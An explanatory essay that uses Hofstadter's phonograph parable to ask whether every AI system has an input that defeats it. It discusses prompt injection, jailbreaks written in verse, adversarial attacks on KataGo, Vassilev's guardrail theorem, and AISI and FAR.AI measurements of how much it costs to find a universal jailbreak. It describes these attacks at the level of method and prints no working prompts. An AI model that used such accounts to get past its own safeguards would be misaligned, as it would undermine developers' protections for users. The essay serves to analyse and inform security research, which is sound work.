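Databases once had a similar weakness. Many websites inserted whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type a command in place of a name and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Nobody has found an equally effective way to separate the two for language models, which have to understand an email to summarise it. If mixing commands with other text is the cause, a design that avoided it would remove the problem, but no such redesign is available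 for arithmetic.

Aaronson points out that the best-known diagonal arguments are negative results. Besides Cantor's and Gödel's, they include the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will halt. Each result covers all systems of a certain kind. A successful prompt injection shows only that one model obeyed one message. More successes would be evidence of a common weakness, but no number of them would prove that every possible model has it. Some proofs about AI safeguards do use diagonal arguments, but they have to start from a precise definition of the safeguard, which the stranger with the email didn't need.

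Qi and Han (2020), in *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable*, connect Gödel with attacks on AI in another way. They start from the fact that more than one rule can fit a set of labelled examples, so a learning program may pick up a rule that agrees with the intended one on every example it has seen but disagrees elsewhere. They call the inputs on which such rules disagree "adversarial examples".

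Their first illustration comes from the logic of "not" and "if… then". They assembled millions of formulas in two classes. The formulas in one class are true whatever their letters stand for, and those in the other are always false. But the classes also fit a second rule, which depends on whether a formula has a proof in a small formal system with four axioms. The two rules classify Peirce's law differently. The law, which can be written "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", is always true but has no proof in this system. A program trained on the examples therefore has no basis for deciding which class the law belongs in.

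A Gödel sentence poses the same problem for arithmetic, since it is true but cannot be proved in its system. Qi and Han conclude that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm can remove the problem.

The two cases are less alike than this suggests. Adding Peirce's law to the four axioms gives a complete system, in which every formula that is always true has a proof, but arithmetic can't be completed by adding an axiom. Qi and Han's definition is also much wider than the usual one, because it doesn't require anybody to have designed the input. Their conclusion is about ambiguous labels. If the person who supplied the formulas had said "sort these by truth", the right answer for Peirce's law would be clear, although a program might still get it wrong. The stranger's email isn't ambiguous in this way, since everyone agrees that the assistant shouldn't have sent the bank statement.

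Attacks that work on many models are harder still to fit to the parable. The Tortoise wrote a new song for each phonograph. In 2025, Bisconti and colleagues found that putting a harmful request into verse often got a model to answer it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, quotes their results. They tried hand-picked poems on 25 models from several developers, and for some developers the poems succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. They also used one standard instruction to turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. (Despite Schneier's title, these are jailbreaks and not prompt injections in the sense used here, because the user makes the request openly and the verse gets it past the model's trained refusal.)

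That standard instruction wasn't based on the design of any particular model. The more likely explanation is that the models share a weakness, perhaps because developers train them on similar text and teach them to refuse requests written in ordinary prose. Similarly, "Rhythm Nation" crashed laptops from competing manufacturers because they contained the same type of hard drive.

Secrecy therefore offers less protection against the poems than it would have against the Tortoise. The Crab could have frustrated the Tortoise, at least for a while, by persuading the manufacturer not to answer letters. Many of the 25 models were proprietary, with undisclosed internal workings, but the poems required no knowledge of those workings.

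## Does every AI system have an input that breaks it?

Three claims about vulnerability are easy to confuse: every system has some input that defeats it, a single input defeats every system, and an attacker can find a working input with reasonable effort. Every lock has a key, for example, but no key opens all locks, and a locked door is still useful because most burglars can't easily make the key.

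In the phonograph story, every player has a fatal record, though not necessarily the same one, since the Tortoise composes a new song for each machine. The story makes fatal records look easy to find, because the manufacturer answers every letter and the Tortoise's calculations always work.

### A virus that consults its detector

The computer scientist Fred Cohen studied this question for computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he argued that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus.

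For any virus detector D, an attacker can write a program that runs D on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. The program spreads if D classifies it as clean and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus, so D is wrong either way.

This diagonal argument works against every detector, but each detector needs its own program. Another detector might classify the program built around D correctly. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, so no virus evades all detectors. For example, if a virus always has 1234567 as its first line, a detector can look for that line. The attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the detector misses the new version.

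Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* also shows that no virus detector can be perfect, but avoids the seemingly contrived program that consults its own detector. The proof starts with any program, prevents it from infecting files, and adds an infection routine at the end. The combined program infects something only if the original part finishes running. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program.

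The argument guarantees that the detector makes an error, but the error may be harmless. If D classifies Cohen's program as a virus, D is mistaken, but the program then does no damage. Evans notes that a detector could catch every virus by flagging every program. Nobody would want such a detector, because no program would run. Companies that sell detectors therefore accept some false alarms and some missed viruses.

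There are other ways around the problem. A real computer has a finite memory, so a program that runs for long enough must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, a detector could wait to see which happens, but 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so the wait could be hopelessly long. A more practical approach is to let a suspicious program change only a temporary copy of the user's files. The computer later deletes the copy, which removes any infected files even if the program is a virus.

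Cohen also concluded that protection is possible for computers that share little or nothing with others, and for machines that can't run arbitrary programs, such as a simple pocket calculator. Most people want their computers to do more than a calculator can, so Cohen thought only limited sharing was practical.

### A theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to prove a similar result for AI. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), he argues that no finite set of guardrails, meaning safeguards of all kinds, can stop every harmful prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In its announcement, NIST even said that every AI system has some prompt that will make it ignore its guardrails.

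In Vassilev's setup, an organisation has a policy that blocks some prompts and allows the rest. Vassilev treats guardrails as "checkers", programs that receive a statement and a proposed proof and accept them only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but printing a million random letters takes a program about as long as the text. Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove, of any particular string, that it needs a program longer than a certain limit, although this is true of infinitely many strings. Vassilev applies the idea to blocked prompts:

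1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because someone can always add harmless text to a blocked prompt and get a longer one that the policy also blocks.
2. Choose a large number, such as a million. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many blocked prompts therefore need a longer program.
3. Suppose the checker can verify this for at least one prompt. A search program could go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs more than a million bits. It would then print that prompt.
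4. The search program is itself short. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. So a program of about 10,000 bits would print a prompt that needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore can't verify any of these truths, however long it searches. The argument works so far, provided that a program can list the blocked prompts.

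Vassilev then concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The truths that the checker can't verify are about the lengths of programs, and the prompts involved are already blocked by the policy. A filter can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print the request. Earlier, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a truth to check, that the policy forbids a particular prompt. A proof that guardrails must fail to recognise some forbidden prompt would come much closer to the conclusion, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

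The theorem doesn't imply that every system it covers has a prompt that defeats it. A system that refuses everything is nearly useless, but it blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, and no prompt can get a harmful answer out of it. The same is true of a system that answers only "What is the capital of France?"

Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Its proof has a further problem in one of its two cases, where short programs can print every blocked prompt. The statement that a blocked prompt needs a long program is therefore false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

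An argument like Cohen's would support a weaker conclusion. Suppose an AI system has to run every harmless program that users send it and refuse every harmful one. If "harmful" means, for example, that the program would infect other files, no safeguard can classify every program correctly. The system could still refuse any program it couldn't verify as harmless, but it would then refuse some harmless ones. Safety and usefulness would therefore conflict, and a developer could choose how much of each to give up.

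Vassilev's practical advice is sensible anyway. In NIST's announcement, he recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly, so that a new attack would require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that breaks a system. Gödel's proof, by contrast, does show how to construct the unprovable sentence. So even if every system did have a fatal prompt, we couldn't learn from Vassilev's theorem how hard it is to find.

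### Three attempts to fix a Go program

Experiments with the board game Go come closer to the Crab's series of phonographs. KataGo is an AI program that plays Go far better than any human. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it had learned to exploit a specific weakness in KataGo, which often failed to detect when a ring of its own stones was about to be captured.

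Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to have the program practise from positions that occur in the attack. The second was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, alternating for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the blind spot.

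The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The results depended on how many "visits" the defender made, roughly the number of positions it examined before each move. KataGo can play at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
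|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers took much less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much as its opponent. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined more positions, so the defence made attacks harder. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack, but one attacker used the unrelated trick of inducing KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. That attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

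In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which beat the May version in the table. This is much like the Crab buying a better phonograph and the Tortoise writing another song.

Three failed defences don't show that every defence would fail, and an unbeatable Go player is possible in principle. Under rules that forbid repeated positions and rule out draws, one of the two sides has a strategy that always wins. A program that followed this strategy on that side could not be beaten. Calculating the strategy for a full-sized board looks hopeless, but because it exists, no argument like Gödel's could prove that every possible Go program is beatable. KataGo's weakness probably comes from how it learned the game. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is its training against itself, since an opponent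 with the same blind spot rarely exposes it.

### The price of a jailbreak

For language models, the best evidence comes from people who try to get past the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. They often look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on most or all harmful requests of a certain kind, though possibly on only one model.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that jailbreaking them is taking more effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, and the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

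In spring 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

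In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI, where several of the Go researchers worked, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

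These results count against the idea that one input defeats every system, since hundreds of attacks worked on the two weaker models and none worked reliably on the other two. They also show how much models on the market at the same time differed in how hard they were to break. They don't show that the stronger two had no input that would break them. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test left out attackers who learn from each refusal and try again. A patient expert might therefore succeed where the automated attacks failed.

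The dollar figures also leave out the attacker's time and skill, and the risk of getting caught. The $58 figure may be too low for a criminal with no expertise, and $14,000 may be too high for an expert.

### Changing the details

Hofstadter tested the Chinese room by changing its details one at a time, and we can now do the same with the phonographs.

If the manufacturer refused to send the plans, the Tortoise would have to experiment to find the sounds that break the record player, but he might still succeed. The programs that beat KataGo didn't have access to its internal workings, although they could see how it evaluated any position. Keeping a design secret is therefore less useful than the story suggests, at least when attackers can try as many inputs as they like.

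Limiting the number of attempts could matter more. The Tortoise needs only one record per phonograph because he works out beforehand how to break it. FAR.AI's tests took several hundred thousand prompts, and a developer who notices a suspicious customer can respond long before that. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). An attacker can open new accounts, so this makes an attack harder but not impossible.

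The Crab also leaves each phonograph unchanged while the Tortoise studies it, whereas developers can keep changing their safeguards. Blocking a known attack is often fairly easy. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But updates protect a system only if they arrive faster than new attacks, and new attackers kept beating KataGo even though its developer kept updating it.

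Narrowing a system's task sometimes makes it harder to break. A timetable assistant that can only choose between prewritten answers will never explain how to make a weapon, whatever someone types. But KataGo only plays Go, and it was still vulnerable. Developers of general models can instead concentrate their defences on the most dangerous requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the AI Security Institute's testing team, the requests that companies had worked hardest to block took much longer to get through than the ten minutes or so needed for others.

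Finally, every successful attack in the story is a disaster, because the record destroys the phonograph the first time the Crab plays it. But if an AI coding assistant works on a copy of a company's files, an attacker who takes control of it may ruin only the copy, and the company can start again. The harm from dangerous information is harder to limit. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, that person still has them even if the developer fixes the safeguard the same day.
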